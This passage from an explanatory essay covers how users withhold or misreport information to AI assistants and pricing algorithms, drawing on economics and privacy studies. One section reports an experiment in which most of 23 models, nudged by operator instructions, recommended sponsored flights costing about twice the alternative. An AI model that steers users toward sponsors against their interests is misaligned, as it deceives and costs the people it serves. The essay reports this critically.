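where *c* is the penalty and *d* is the size of the larger error. With *c* = 8 and *d* = 3, the right-hand side is 8/7, or about 1.14, so a night worker would still gain by lying. The assistant would use night work only after an extraordinary run of errors had pushed the estimate up to about 4. The user would then get about 4.1 or 8.1 reminders, and 6 is slightly closer to 4.1.

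However, such a run of errors soon becomes very unlikely as the number of people grows. With 20 people of each kind, its probability is below one in a million, so lying would almost never make a difference. Eliaz and Spiegler acknowledge that developers also normally lower the penalty as they collect more data, but they leave open how fast it has to fall to make honesty the best choice.

### Many characteristics

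Users have another reason to lie because assistants know more than one thing about them, and this reason remains even when the data are perfect. In *On incentive-compatible estimators* (2022), Eliaz and Spiegler show that ignoring several small effects can add up to a large error. Suppose working nights adds 4.1 to the ideal number of reminders, while living with a partner and keeping a paper diary each subtract 3.9. Half of all people have each trait, independently, and the assistant again ignores effects smaller than 4. It therefore takes only night work into account and subtracts the average effect of the other two traits, 3.9 in total, from everyone's number.

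A user with none of these traits wants 10 reminders but gets 6.1, because the assistant subtracts 1.95 for each trait it ignores. If the user falsely claims to work nights, they get 10.2, which is close to the number they want, but the assistant now has a false entry about their job.

Whether a user gains by lying depends on how they think their traits affect the ideal number. A user with no idea whether each trait raises or lowers that number has no reason to lie. If the user expects all the traits to have similar effects in the same direction, they are most tempted to lie when they have very few of the traits or nearly all of them. With browsing history, this means that people with only a few cookies have the most to gain by deleting them.

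Caner and Eliaz (2021), in *Non-Manipulable Machine Learning*, study a case closer to modern practice, in which the system may have more characteristics than people to learn from. They analyse *lasso*, a standard method whose penalty grows with the size of each estimated effect, shrinking all the estimates and setting many of them to zero. They prove that honesty is best in large samples if few enough characteristics matter, the penalty stays above a certain level, and some technical conditions hold. A higher penalty made lying more attractive in the model with one characteristic, but with hundreds of characteristics, a penalty that is too *low* can have that effect because lasso then keeps many irrelevant ones. A user who expects this can report zero for those characteristics to cancel their effect.

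Their simulations suggest that keeping users honest can make the system much less accurate. In one, the system had data on 400 people and 500 characteristics, 20 of which mattered. An honest user's expected squared error was 24.4, compared with 24.7 for a user who shifted every answer by 0.2 and 334 for one who shifted every answer by 5. But a system that ignored all the characteristics would have had an expected squared error of about 33, so the penalty that kept users honest also discarded most of the useful information. The simulations also did not test users who change only selected answers, as someone trying to exploit the system would. *Should Humans Lie to Machines* (Caner and Eliaz, 2024) extends the theory to a nonlinear method.

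Developers can't always detect such lies from the overall pattern of answers. Caner and Eliaz give the example of a trait that half of all users have. If everyone lies about it, half will still say "yes".

### What this means for current assistants

These theorems don't apply directly to language models, which don't calculate a separate effect for each fact about a user and drop the small ones. But an assistant can overreact to a true statement. In the test about running a generator, a stored preference for short answers made models more likely to leave out critical safety information. A user who knew this would be safer keeping that preference to themselves, even though the assistant was trying to follow it.

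The users in these models know what kinds of errors the system makes, but real users would rarely know this in advance. In *Strategic Information Disclosure to Classification Algorithms*, Hagenbach and Salas (2025) asked people to hide a trait from a simple algorithm by choosing which other traits to reveal. Explaining how the algorithm worked helped them notice correlations they had missed, but also made them overthink. Well-planned lies to a helpful assistant are therefore probably less common than habits learned by trial and error, such as leaving out a detail that once produced a bad answer.

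These habits can benefit both the user and the system, as the horror fan's habit of ignoring comedies does. According to *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives* (2022), this is likely when users want accurate predictions, their beliefs are roughly right and the system can correct their mistakes.

### The effort of explaining what you want

Users may also withhold a preference because explaining it takes too long. Someone who asks for a wedding speech could describe exactly how sentimental it should be, or accept a draft that is close enough. Castro, Gao and Martin (2023), in *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls*, model this choice. The AI knows how tastes vary across the population but not what this user wants, so it combines the user's instructions with the average taste:

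result = *w* × (taste the user conveyed) + (1 − *w*) × (average taste)

The weight *w* rises from 0 towards 1 as the instructions become more precise. Conveying a taste with weight *w* costs the user (λ/2) × ln(1/(1 − *w*)), where λ (lambda) measures how hard it is to explain a taste to the AI. This cost grows without limit as *w* approaches 1, so nobody explains their taste perfectly. The user either chooses the *w* that minimises the squared error plus the cost of explaining, or does the task alone at a fixed cost.

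The table shows the results of these formulas with λ = 1 and a cost of 1.2 for working alone. Tastes are in standard deviations from the average.

| Distance from average taste | What the user does | Average result | Squared error | Cost of effort | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Accepts the default | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.85 | Accepts the default | 0 | 0.72 | 0 | 0.72 |
| 1 | Explains a little | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.85 |
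| 2 | Explains more | 1.57 | 0.36 | 0.76 | 1.12 |
| 3 | Works alone | 3 | 0 | 1.20 | 1.20 |

People with unusual tastes have the highest total loss, but those with moderately unusual tastes get results furthest from what they want. In this example, the error is largest for users about 0.87 standard deviations from the average, who find the default just good enough to accept. About 61 percent of users are closer to the average than this and tell the AI nothing about their taste. An assistant that treats an accepted draft as a sign that the user liked it will record all of them as having average tastes.

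Users of the AI get results that are, on average, closer to the middle than their own tastes, unless their tastes are exactly average. Castro and colleagues prove that when everyone uses the AI, the results vary less than people's tastes do, and that they become more alike as it gets harder for users to explain what they want. As evidence that this happens in practice, they cite an experiment by Doshi and Hauser (2024), in which stories written with AI help were more alike than stories written without it. That fits the model, but the writers may simply have taken similar ideas from the AI. The model assumes that tastes vary along a single scale and never change, and that users know exactly how the AI will respond.

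If developers train the next AI on these results, it learns a narrower range of tastes, and users with unusual tastes must work harder to get what they want. Castro and colleagues prove that all the results eventually become identical if everyone keeps using the AI, λ stays the same and all tastes are within a fixed distance of the average. This doesn't happen if people can do the work themselves with a fixed amount of effort. As the AI's results become more alike, people with unusual tastes stop using it, and their own work makes the training data more varied again. In simulations, the AI then improved enough that they returned, and the cycle repeated.

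Developers can reduce the problem by making preferences easier to express, for example through voice input or by remembering what users have said before, though memory requires the assistant to store more about them. Developers can also add human work to the training data. In the simulations, adding work from the 1 percent of people with the most extreme tastes kept the variance of the results at 0.57, compared with 1 for the population's tastes, while adding work from the 50 percent closest to the average kept it at only 0.05. The most useful data therefore come from people with the rarest tastes, who may also be the easiest to identify from their work.

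## Shoppers who hide what they would pay

Every dollar a buyer saves on the price is a dollar the seller loses. A shop that learns how much a customer values a product can charge that customer more, so customers who expect this have a reason to seem less interested than they are. AI assistants now search for products on users' behalf, while some of the companies that run them earn money from sellers who want to reach those users.

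### Refusing a good price

Suppose a buyer values a good at 10 and would like one today and another tomorrow. Today's price is 8. If the buyer accepts, the shop concludes that it can charge more and asks for 10 tomorrow, so the buyer gains 2 today and nothing tomorrow. If the buyer refuses, the shop asks for only 4 tomorrow, and the buyer gains 6. With δ (delta) as the weight the buyer gives to tomorrow's gains relative to today's, refusing is better if

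6δ > 2, which means δ > 1/3.

Nearly every buyer in this position cares enough about the future that they should refuse to pay 8. The shop then records that the buyer will not pay 8, when in fact they would have paid 10. This is misreporting, even though the buyer has said nothing false.

The shop also loses. If it charged 8 on both days regardless of what the buyer did, it would sell two goods and receive 16. By trying to learn what the buyer would pay, it sells only one and receives 4. *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers* attributes such losses to a lack of commitment. The shop would do better if it could promise not to use what it learns on the first day, but buyers have no reason to believe that promise.

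A shop that understands the trick will not always lower its price. If more than 40 percent of the people who refuse value the good at 10, and the rest value it at 4, the shop earns more by charging all of them 10. But if refusing always led to a price of 10, buyers who value the good at 10 would stop refusing, and the shop would again do best to charge 4. In the likely outcome, some of these buyers bluff and the shop sometimes keeps its price at 10. When it does, buyers who value the good at 4 go without it.

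In *Strategic Responses to Personalized Pricing and Demand for Privacy*, Bó, Chen and Hakimov (2023) told participants that a statistical model would set their price from their answers to a survey about personal characteristics. Participants manipulated their answers to influence their price, and did so more successfully when the survey's subject resembled the product. When the survey seemed unrelated to the product, they asked for less privacy and made worse choices about it. A company could therefore get more honest data by setting prices from information that seems irrelevant, but only because customers don't see how it will affect them.

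Porat's *Bargaining with Algorithms* reports an experiment closer to the two-day example. An algorithm repeatedly offered participants a $10 gift card at a price based on their earlier decisions to buy or refuse. Porat treats refusals as a form of bargaining that could give consumers back some market power.

### What a seller can learn from a patient buyer

With more than two rounds, the seller has more chances to learn and the buyer has more to gain by misleading it. *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) studies this problem for online advertising, where the buyer is an advertiser who may bid for thousands of ad slots a day. In each of *T* rounds, the seller offers one item at a price between 0 and 1, and the buyer accepts or refuses. The seller announces its pricing algorithm in advance and keeps to it, and the buyer chooses the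 strategy with the highest total gain.

An ordinary learning algorithm does badly here. If the buyer refuses every price above 0.01, the algorithm correctly learns that nothing above 0.01 sells, and the faster it learns, the sooner the buyer gets the low price. Amin and colleagues therefore measure the seller's loss against what an honest buyer would have paid:

strategic regret = *T* × *p*\* × Pr(*v* ≥ *p*\*) − expected revenue from the strategic buyer

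Here *v* is the buyer's value for the item, and *p*\* is the best single price for a seller who knows how likely each value is. The result depends on the buyer's patience. Let γₜ (gamma) be the weight the buyer gives to a gain in round *t*, and let *T*_γ be the sum of these weights over all rounds. For any algorithm the seller might choose, there is a buyer against whom

strategic regret ≥ *T*_γ / 12.

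If the buyer is as patient as the seller, every weight is 1 and *T*_γ equals *T*. The seller then loses at least a twelfth of the maximum price per round on average, however long they trade. If each round counts for 1 percent less to the buyer than the one before, *T*_γ never exceeds 100, and the seller's minimum total loss stops growing at about 8 times the maximum price.

Amin and colleagues also show that the seller can learn from an impatient buyer. Their simplest algorithm starts at a price of 1, lowers it by a fixed percentage after each refusal, and never raises it. The buyer can still refuse in order to lower later prices, but misses a purchase each time. The table applies this method to a buyer who values each item at 0.80, with a million rounds and a cut of about 0.1 percent per refusal. An honest buyer would start buying at 0.80.

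| Weight on the next round relative to this one | *T*_γ | Refusals before the first purchase | Price from then on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 318 | 0.73 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 916 | 0.40 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 2,622 | 0.07 |

When the buyer's value varies from round to round, the seller can alternate between testing a range of prices and charging the one that earned most. A buyer who lies during the tests gives up purchases they wanted, so they lose more by lying when the tests are longer. *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2014) improved on the simpler algorithm by deterring buyers from refusing prices below their value. According to *Reserve Pricing in Repeated Second-Price Auctions with Strategic Bidders* (2019), when an impatient buyer has a fixed value, the best algorithms lose revenue in proportion to log log *T*, where *T* is the number of rounds.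 That loss barely grows even over millions of rounds. If the buyer values future purchases as much as present ones, the loss still grows in proportion to *T*.

The assumption that buyers are less patient than sellers fits advertisers, since an ad for a film is almost worthless long after the film opens. It also fits a shopper who needs a flight tomorrow, but not one who would like new headphones at some point this year. Software that tracks prices and waits to buy could make more shoppers patient. But few shoppers know how a shop's algorithm works, and the theorem describes the worst case for the seller, so sellers' actual losses may be much smaller.

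The theory also suggests a remedy that reduces intrusion, which is to set each customer's price only from other people's purchases. Refusing to buy then can't lower a customer's own later prices, so the customer has no reason to bluff. Amin and colleagues prove that a shop facing fully patient buyers can do no better than treating each sale as a separate transaction, so it would lose nothing by deleting those buyers' individual histories. But the histories of impatient buyers are still worth money to the shop, so it has no commercial reason to delete them.

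### When silence counts as an answer

Customers who don't want to bluff might keep quiet about what they would pay. Silence protects them less if other customers can prove that they would pay little. Economists call the process behind this *unravelling*, and Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each described it in 1981.

Suppose a shop has five customers who value a product at 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, but it can't tell them apart. Its best single price is 6, which three customers pay, bringing in 18. Suppose customers can then prove their exact value, and the shop charges anyone who does so 1 less than that value. The customers at 2 and 4 provide proof because they would otherwise get nothing. The customer at 6 does too, to save 1. The shop can now infer that any silent customer values the product at 8 or 10, so it raises the price for silent customers to 8. The customer at 8 then provides proof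 and pays 7. Only the customer at 10 is left, so the shop raises the price for silent customers to 10, and this customer also provides proof and pays 9.

By the end, the shop treats silence as evidence that a customer would pay the most. Three customers are each better off by 1, but the customer who would pay 8 now gains 1 instead of 2, and the customer who would pay 10 gains 1 instead of 4. The shop now receives 25. Nobody forced these last two customers to reveal anything, and a rule requiring their consent would not have protected them.

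Unravelling can stop early for several reasons. If providing proof took each customer time or trouble worth more than 1, nobody in this example would do it and the price would stay at 6. The shop also has to believe that silent customers could have provided proof, since otherwise silence may only mean that they had none. Finally, the shop has to draw the right conclusion from silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory game in which one player could reveal private information to another. Players revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, but many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. A company that tests its prices on millions of customers gets such feedback all the time, so it may be harder to fool.

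*Voluntary Disclosure and Personalized Pricing* (Ali, Lewis and Vasserman, 2019) argues that control over disclosure can still help buyers, depending on what they can prove and how many sellers there are. The paper first considers a single seller and an all-or-nothing choice, like the choice between allowing tracking and blocking it. If buyers reveal the most they would pay, the seller charges them exactly that, so they gain nothing by revealing it. One possible outcome is complete unravelling, and another is that all buyers stay silent and pay the ordinary price. No buyer does better in any outcome than they would without personalised prices.

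The result changes if customers can prove that their value lies within a range. Suppose values are spread evenly between $0 and $100, so the best single price is $50. Customers who value the product at $25 to $50 prove only that their value is in that range. The shop's best price for them is $25, because charging more would lose too many sales. Those between $12.50 and $25 pay $12.50, and the same pattern continues for lower values. Someone who would pay $80 can't prove a lower value and still pays $50. Averaged over all customers, the buyer's gain rises from $12.50 to $16.67 and the shop's revenue from $25 to $33.33, and no customer is worse off.

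With two competing sellers, even an all-or-nothing choice about disclosure can help the customer. In Ali and colleagues' example, the shops stand at opposite ends of a line, at −1 and 1. A customer's distance from a shop, which can represent travel or a dislike of the product, is added to the shop's price to give the total cost. Without disclosure, both shops charge 2. A customer at 0.8, who strongly prefers the shop at 1, reveals this only to the other shop, hiding it from the shop that could exploit it. The other shop cuts its price to zero to try to win the sale. The preferred shop, knowing that the customer has a cheap alternative, charges 1, and the customer's total cost falls from 2.2 to 1.2.

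These benefits depend on proof that shops trust. They also depend on customers coordinating on the same ranges, because the model allows other outcomes in which disclosure hurts customers. Ali and colleagues suggest that an intermediary could verify a fact such as income and pass on only a range. An assistant that already holds a user's details could do this without collecting more, but the user would have to trust it not to reveal more than the range. That is harder if sellers are paying the company that runs the assistant.

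### Shopping agents that give the buyer away

A user who keeps their budget secret may still reveal it through the assistant that shops for them. In *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026), one language model shopped for wireless headphones by talking to another that acted as the seller. In half of the 720 conversations, the buyer's instructions described a person, such as a consultant who flies often, without giving a budget. In the other half, the instructions gave a budget and told the model to keep it secret. A third model read each conversation and estimated the most the buyer would pay, which the researchers had set at between $50 and $500.

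Every extra $100 of intended budget raised the estimate by about $100 when the instructions described a person, but by only $21 when they gave a secret number. Removing every mention of the person's job, hobbies and finances from the conversations lowered the first figure only to $93. The model playing a student had hesitated over a $40 price difference, while the one playing an audio enthusiast had asked about technical details and accepted high prices, and telling an assistant not to discuss its user would not hide this behaviour.

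Individual estimates were less accurate than the averages. Only 58 percent came within 25 percent of the intended budget. When the researchers removed dollar amounts from the conversations, the model still ranked the six types of buyer correctly but overestimated their budgets by hundreds of dollars. More importantly, the buyers were invented. The experiment counted $50 as the correct answer for a student, but a real student might save for months to buy $300 headphones. The experiment therefore shows that one model can recognise the kind of shopper another is imitating. A seller's records could be wrong about someone whose spending doesn't fit their description, even if that person said nothing false.

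The results suggest that users give a shopping agent a confidential spending limit and only the personal details it needs for the purchase. Alavi and Nozari propose changing how agents deal with sellers, for instance by adding an intermediary that makes buyers anonymous, though this would make the help less personal.

### Advertising in assistants

A developer that sells ads has a reason to learn what its assistant's users want to buy, even if it never sets prices. *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* lists Perplexity, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's AI Mode and Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus among the services that carried or tested ads before ChatGPT did. According to *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), Meta has announced that it will use conversations with its AI to target ads on its social networks, except in the UK, the EU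 and South Korea. Meta says it will exclude conversations about health, sexual orientation or political views.

ChatGPT users who turn off ad personalisation still see ads based on the current conversation. Temporary Chats show no ads and don't use or update memory, so users can ask about a purchase there without adding it to their record. Free-plan users can also remove ads by accepting fewer messages and losing some tools. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of "Sponsored Agents", which let users who click an ad chat with an agent that a business has paid for. Advertisers see any messages that users send them directly, so users may need to be more careful about mentioning a budget in a sponsored chat than in an ordinary one.

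Experiments show what could happen if an operator let sponsors influence an assistant's answers, which OpenAI says it does not do. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes a study by Wu and colleagues in which the operator's instructions gently encouraged 23 leading models to favour sponsored flights. Most of the models recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. A commission on each sale would give an operator the same reason to steer users. *Just Ask for a Table* also reports that a simple request for a table, about 30 tokens (words or parts of words) long, defeated sponsored recommendations in twelve models. Users give up no privacy by making this request, but they have to suspect the problem before they think of asking.

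### Whether users tell these assistants less

No published study appears to have measured whether advertising or sales commissions in a working assistant change what users tell it. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and that users rarely dismissed ads, but it didn't say what the metrics were or whether users had become less open. Trust metrics could miss that change, because a user can keep trusting ChatGPT's recipes but stop mentioning their debts.

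In the closest experiment, reported in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026) gave 610 people a choice between a standard basket of products worth 20 coins and an AI-personalised one worth 35. To get the personalised basket, people had to share three facts about themselves, which might leak to a pricing algorithm and raise a later price by 30 coins, or 60 cents. In a comparison group, people also shared personal data, but the possible price increase came from a lottery instead of a leak. Comparing the two groups separates dislike of the leak from dislike of losing money.

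When the researchers stated that the chance of a price increase was 30 percent, about half the participants shared their data, whatever the cause of the increase. When they said only that the chance was between 10 and 50 percent, 56 percent of the lottery group shared. Only 42 percent shared when a leak would expose their attitudes to risk, waiting and generosity, and 34 percent when it would expose their age, gender and income. The difference between 42 and 34 percent was not statistically significant. Sharing would have paid more on average unless the chance was as high as 50 percent, so many people gave up money to avoid a vaguely described leak. This suggests that a company could encourage openness by stating precisely how it will use an answer. But the participants could only share or decline, so the experiment did not test false answers, and a leak is different from advertising that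 a company openly announces.

*Ads that Talk Back* (2024) tested a chatbot that inserted personalised ads into its answers, with 179 participants. Even when the chatbot labelled the ads, 49 percent of participants didn't notice any. Answers with unlabelled ads seemed more credible and helpful than answers without ads, whereas labelled ads made the chatbot seem less trustworthy and more intrusive. However, participants didn't know beforehand that the chatbot carried ads, so they had no reason to hold anything back. People who worry about ads don't necessarily hold back either. Many of the women in the study of reproductive health had told chatbots sensitive things despite their concern about targeted ads.

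Comparing ChatGPT users who see ads with those who have removed them would not settle whether ads change how much people disclose, because people who accept fewer messages to avoid ads probably already differ from the rest in this. OpenAI could instead compare the same kinds of conversation before and after ads arrive in a country, using countries without ads as a control. But it would have to search chats for debts, pregnancies and other things users might prefer to hide, which would give users another reason to leave these out.

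## Who agrees to share personal data, and who does not

The shop in the unravelling example could rightly assume that a silent customer would pay the most, because its customers cared only about the price. Real people also keep quiet for reasons unrelated to money. Some would rather not tell a stranger their income even if the stranger could do nothing with it. A developer who can't tell these people from those with something to hide will misjudge one group or the other.

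### Two reasons to say nothing

Lin (2022), in *Valuing Intrinsic and Instrumental Preferences for Privacy*, separates the two motives. An *instrumental* preference for privacy is the wish to avoid the worse treatment that a fact would bring. An *intrinsic* preference is a dislike of sharing as such. In Lin's model, a person shares a fact if

payment > *c* + Δ*T*,

where *c* is how much the person dislikes sharing it, in money, and Δ*T* is what they expect to lose once the company knows it. Δ*T* is negative for someone who expects to gain.

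Lin gives the example of drivers deciding whether to let an insurer record how they drive. In an illustration with invented numbers, the insurer pays each of 1,000 drivers $10 a month for the recordings and also uses them to set premiums.

| | Drivers | Dislike of tracking (*c*) | Expected loss (Δ*T*) | Share if $10 exceeds | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 200 | $0 | $20 | $20 | Refuse |
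| Careful, don't mind tracking | 500 | $0 | −$5 | −$5 | Share |
| Careful, dislike tracking | 300 | $30 | −$5 | $25 | Refuse |

Of the 500 drivers who refuse, 200 are risky. An insurer that believes only risky drivers have a reason to refuse will wrongly classify the other 300 as risky. One that believes people refuse only out of dislike of sharing data will assume that the refusers drive like those who shared, who are all careful, and will miss all 200 risky drivers.

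Acting on the first mistake also pressures careful drivers to share their data. If the insurer charged everyone who refused tracking an extra $16 a month, the 300 careful drivers would accept tracking they dislike, because they would dislike the charge more. The risky drivers would share too, for the same reason.

People who refuse for different reasons react differently to a change in how the company uses the data. If the insurer credibly promised not to use the recordings to set premiums, the risky drivers would take the $10, while the 300 careful drivers would still refuse.

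### An experiment that recorded the answers first

Researchers can rarely measure this kind of bias, because they don't know what the people who refused would have said. Lin collected the answers first and asked for permission to share them afterwards. Members of an online panel filled in what looked like an ordinary market survey, with questions about income, children and plans to buy a smartwatch or other digital device. They could answer "prefer not to say". Once they could no longer change their answers, Lin asked which ones they would share with a smartwatch maker, usually in return for a better chance of winning a gift card. The analysis covered 2,583 people.

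Some participants earned the same amount for each answer they shared, whatever the answer was. Others were told that the company wanted customers with high incomes and plans to buy, and would pay those people more and the rest less. Refusals in the first group measure dislike of sharing itself, and the difference in refusals between the groups measures the effect of basing pay on income and plans to buy.

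When the company offered nothing, 50 percent of participants shared their gender, 36 percent their income and 29 percent how many children they had. An average payment of 33 cents per answer raised these figures to 70, 56 and 53 percent. Lin estimates that participants valued a full set of demographic answers at $10.34 on average, but that a company would have to pay $29.72 per person to get them from 97.5 percent of participants. A company that pays less gets its data from the people who mind sharing it least. Lin expects these dollar amounts to be higher in the general population, because people who join survey panels are probably more willing to share than most.

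In Lin's 2021 manuscript, the bias in shared data depended on the question. When answers had no consequences, the people who shared their purchase plans were no keener to buy than the whole group. When keen buyers earned more, the shared answers made participants look keener than they were, though this result fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.065). Shared incomes showed no clear bias in either case. Richer participants had more to gain from sharing, but in the raw data they also seemed to dislike it more, which largely offset the incentive. The correlations behind this explanation are small, and another passage in the manuscript describes the people who most disliked sharing as *less* wealthy.

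Lin also simulated a company that guesses the incomes customers refuse to share. When the company assumed that refusers had the lowest income in the data, because poorer people had a reason to hide theirs, it greatly overestimated how many customers were poor. When it assigned refusers the median of the shared incomes, it still overestimated the number of poor customers, but by less.

In Lin's simulated smartwatch market, letting the pricing model treat a refusal to share data as a fact about the customer brought the average price close to the best one but hardly improved the prices set for individuals. The best prices averaged $199. A model that ignored refusals set an average of $179, while one that took them into account set $194. The profit lost through missing data fell only from $2,441 to $2,384 per thousand customers, which is well within the margin of error. The people who refused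 differed too much from one another for the company to learn much about any one of them from a refusal. Customers also paid more on average once the company could use their refusals.

### Refusing to state an income

The largest record of refusals is in *Shifts in Privacy Concerns* (Goldfarb and Tucker, 2012), which used about 3.2 million responses to online advertising surveys from 2001 to 2008. About 15 percent of respondents declined to state their income, compared with under 0.5 percent for any other question. Their answers would bring them no obvious reward or penalty, so most of those who refused probably did so because they disliked sharing the information.

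The share of people who refused to state their income rose by 1.3 percentage points a year. It was 4.6 points higher at age 45 than at 25, and 4.6 points higher among women than among men. By these estimates, a woman of 65 was about 14 points more likely to refuse than a man of 25. A model trained on the stated incomes would therefore learn least about older women. The gap between older and younger people was also widening.

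People's sense of what was private also seems to have broadened. In 2001, respondents were 2.4 percentage points more likely to withhold their income after questions about health or financial products than after questions about films or groceries. That difference shrank each year and would have disappeared after about eight years. Goldfarb and Tucker attribute a quarter of the overall rise to this change. They leave the rest unexplained, and part of it may be due to changes in who took the surveys.

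The data don't show whether the people who refused were rich or poor. Age, sex, year, location and survey topic together explained only about 2 percent of the variation in who refused. A developer who knew all five would still have had little idea who was missing, which limits how well a correction based on these factors can work.

### How the wording of a request changes who is in the data

Companies can influence who shares by changing how they ask. Lin and Strulov-Shlain (2024), in *Choice Architecture, Privacy Valuations, and Selection Bias in Consumer Data*, asked 5,028 Facebook users for the lowest price at which they would sell five kinds of data, including their posts, likes and list of friends. A computer then drew an offer at random from $0 to $95. Participants' answers affected whether they sold but not the price they received, so they had no reason to exaggerate within that range.

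The researchers varied the default (sharing, not sharing, or none) and the range of prices that participants saw first ($0 to $50 or $50 to $100). Participants asked for about 22 percent less when sharing was the default than when they had to choose it. They asked for about 37 percent less when they saw the lower price range than when they saw the higher one. But refusals to sell at any price were more common with the lower range, at 21.2 percent of answers compared with 15.5 percent.

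Younger, poorer and less educated participants asked for less money for their data on average, and the design of the request influenced them more. A design that collects as much data as possible therefore attracts more of the people who were already the most willing to share. When Lin and Strulov-Shlain averaged over all the designs, low and high earners were about equally willing to share at any given price. When the design made sharing the default and used the lower price range, low earners were more willing. The researchers calculate that a company should switch to a more balanced design if it values a 10 percent reduction in bias more than a 0.36 percent increase in data.

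Most of this effect came from the price range. People who asked low prices were clearly more sensitive to the range (a correlation of −0.46), but hardly any more sensitive to the default (−0.04). The experiment therefore doesn't show that default settings, which are far more common on real websites, bias data in the same way. Lin and Strulov-Shlain say the experiment shows that such biases can arise, and caution that the pattern may differ elsewhere.

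Consent rules also change the data. European websites lost 12.5 percent of their recorded traffic after the EU began requiring consent in 2018, according to an estimate by Aridor, Che and Salz that Lin cites. Aridor and colleagues, who studied travel websites, also found that the remaining visitors could be tracked for longer. This can happen even if nobody's travel habits change. In an invented example, a site has 100 visitors who each come ten times, and ten of them delete their cookies after every visit. The site records 90 people with ten visits each and 100 apparent strangers with one visit each, an average of 5.3 visits. If those ten people can decline tracking and do so, the strangers disappear from the records and the average rises to ten. The data look better, but they no longer include the site's most private visitors.

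Chatbots also rely on defaults. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026) reports that ChatGPT uses people's conversations for training unless they opt out, and that the setting is hard to find. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* reports a survey of 3,270 UK adults in which most chatbot users didn't know that their data could train models or that they could opt out. Leaving the setting on is therefore weak evidence that a user is happy to share. Users who turn it off are probably better informed than most, so leaving them out also biases the training data.

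### What users keep from chatbots

Most studies of chatbots ask people what they share instead of observing their choices. In *AI is from the devil*, Zufferey, Gaballah and colleagues (2025) surveyed 422 people in several countries, including 138 who used only online services such as ChatGPT and 122 who also ran a model on their own computer. For each subject, the table shows how many people in each group had never told an online service about it, and how many of the online-only group weren't at all worried about a service having that information.

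| Subject | Never shared, online-only users | Never shared, users who also run a local model | Not at all worried, online-only users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex and dating | 68% | 40% | 24% |
| Religion | 62% | 30% | 62% |
| Wealth | 62% | 36% | 9% |
| Mental health | 54% | 20% | 26% |
| Political views | 52% | 27% | 43% |
| Physical health | 39% | 18% | 23% |

Over 90 percent of online-only users had never shared a password or a criminal record, while about three-quarters had mentioned their job or education. But users may not have deliberately withheld the subjects they never mentioned. Religion and wealth were equally likely to go unmentioned, yet 62 percent of online-only users weren't at all worried about revealing their religion, compared with 9 percent for wealth. Many people probably never had a reason to mention their religion, whereas silence about money is more likely to be deliberate.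 Zufferey and colleagues acknowledge that the survey can't show whether a particular person withheld something on purpose. An assistant's memory can't show this either, because the information is missing in both cases.

People who run a local model can discuss private matters without sending them to a company, yet they told online services more about almost everything than people who used only online services did. Half of them gave privacy as a reason for running a local model, but slightly more said they wanted one that was always available. They also used online services more often and for more purposes, including emotional support, which gave them more occasions to reveal things. The two groups were about equally worried. How much people share therefore seems to depend more on how much they use chatbots than on how worried they are.

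People who didn't use chatbots were more worried about services having their data, especially health data. About three-quarters of them were at least moderately worried about a service having data on their physical health, compared with about half of online-only users. But only 10 percent of the non-users who gave a reason for not using chatbots mentioned a lack of trust, while 65 percent said they had no need or opportunity. A developer that learns only from chats will therefore hear less from people who worry about privacy, even if most non-users stayed away for other reasons.

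Many users share personal data despite worrying about privacy. In a survey of 300 American ChatGPT users, 82 percent considered chatbot conversations sensitive, but 47 percent discussed their health with ChatGPT and 35 percent discussed their finances (Tran, Lu and colleagues, *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, 2025). People may want the help enough to accept the risk. In *Data Privacy and Digital Demand*, Chen, Huang and colleagues found that people with more privacy concerns also had greater demand for digital services, which offset those concerns.

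A user's stated attitudes are therefore a poor predictor of what they will share. In *PrivacySim*, Flemings and Annavaram (2026) gave nine language models information about 1,000 people from five earlier studies, including the two by Zufferey and Tran, and asked the models to predict each person's answers about sharing data. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched 40.4 percent of the answers. Most of the studies used a five-point scale, on which random guessing would match 20 percent. Stated attitudes to privacy were often not the most useful information, and the most experienced chatbot users were the hardest to predict.

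### Whether control makes users more open

Tran and colleagues also had each participant judge 30 imaginary cases in which someone received their ChatGPT conversations. Participants found a case more acceptable if they had consented or if the conversations were anonymous and free of identifying details. The recipient (a hospital or a technology company) and the purpose (research or advertising) made no detectable difference. Someone who feared only worse treatment should mind an insurer more than a university, so this result fits a dislike of sharing itself. It could also mean that people doubt that any recipient would keep the data to itself. Participants were judging what happens to conversations that have already taken place, so the study doesn't show that better consent procedures would lead people to reveal more in them.

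Tools that let users control what they share can also make an assistant's record of them less accurate. Hadi Nezhad and colleagues watched ten computer science students do everyday tasks, such as drafting emails, on a copy of ChatGPT. In the first session, the students concentrated on the tasks and paid little attention to privacy. In the second, a panel highlighted names, addresses and similar details before the students sent each message, and offered to remove them, make them vaguer or replace them with false ones. The students then protected more details, sometimes including ones the panel had missed. Because the panel always came second, practice may account for part of the change, and the students were handling details supplied by the researchers instead of their own. An assistant with a memory could store the false details as facts about the user.

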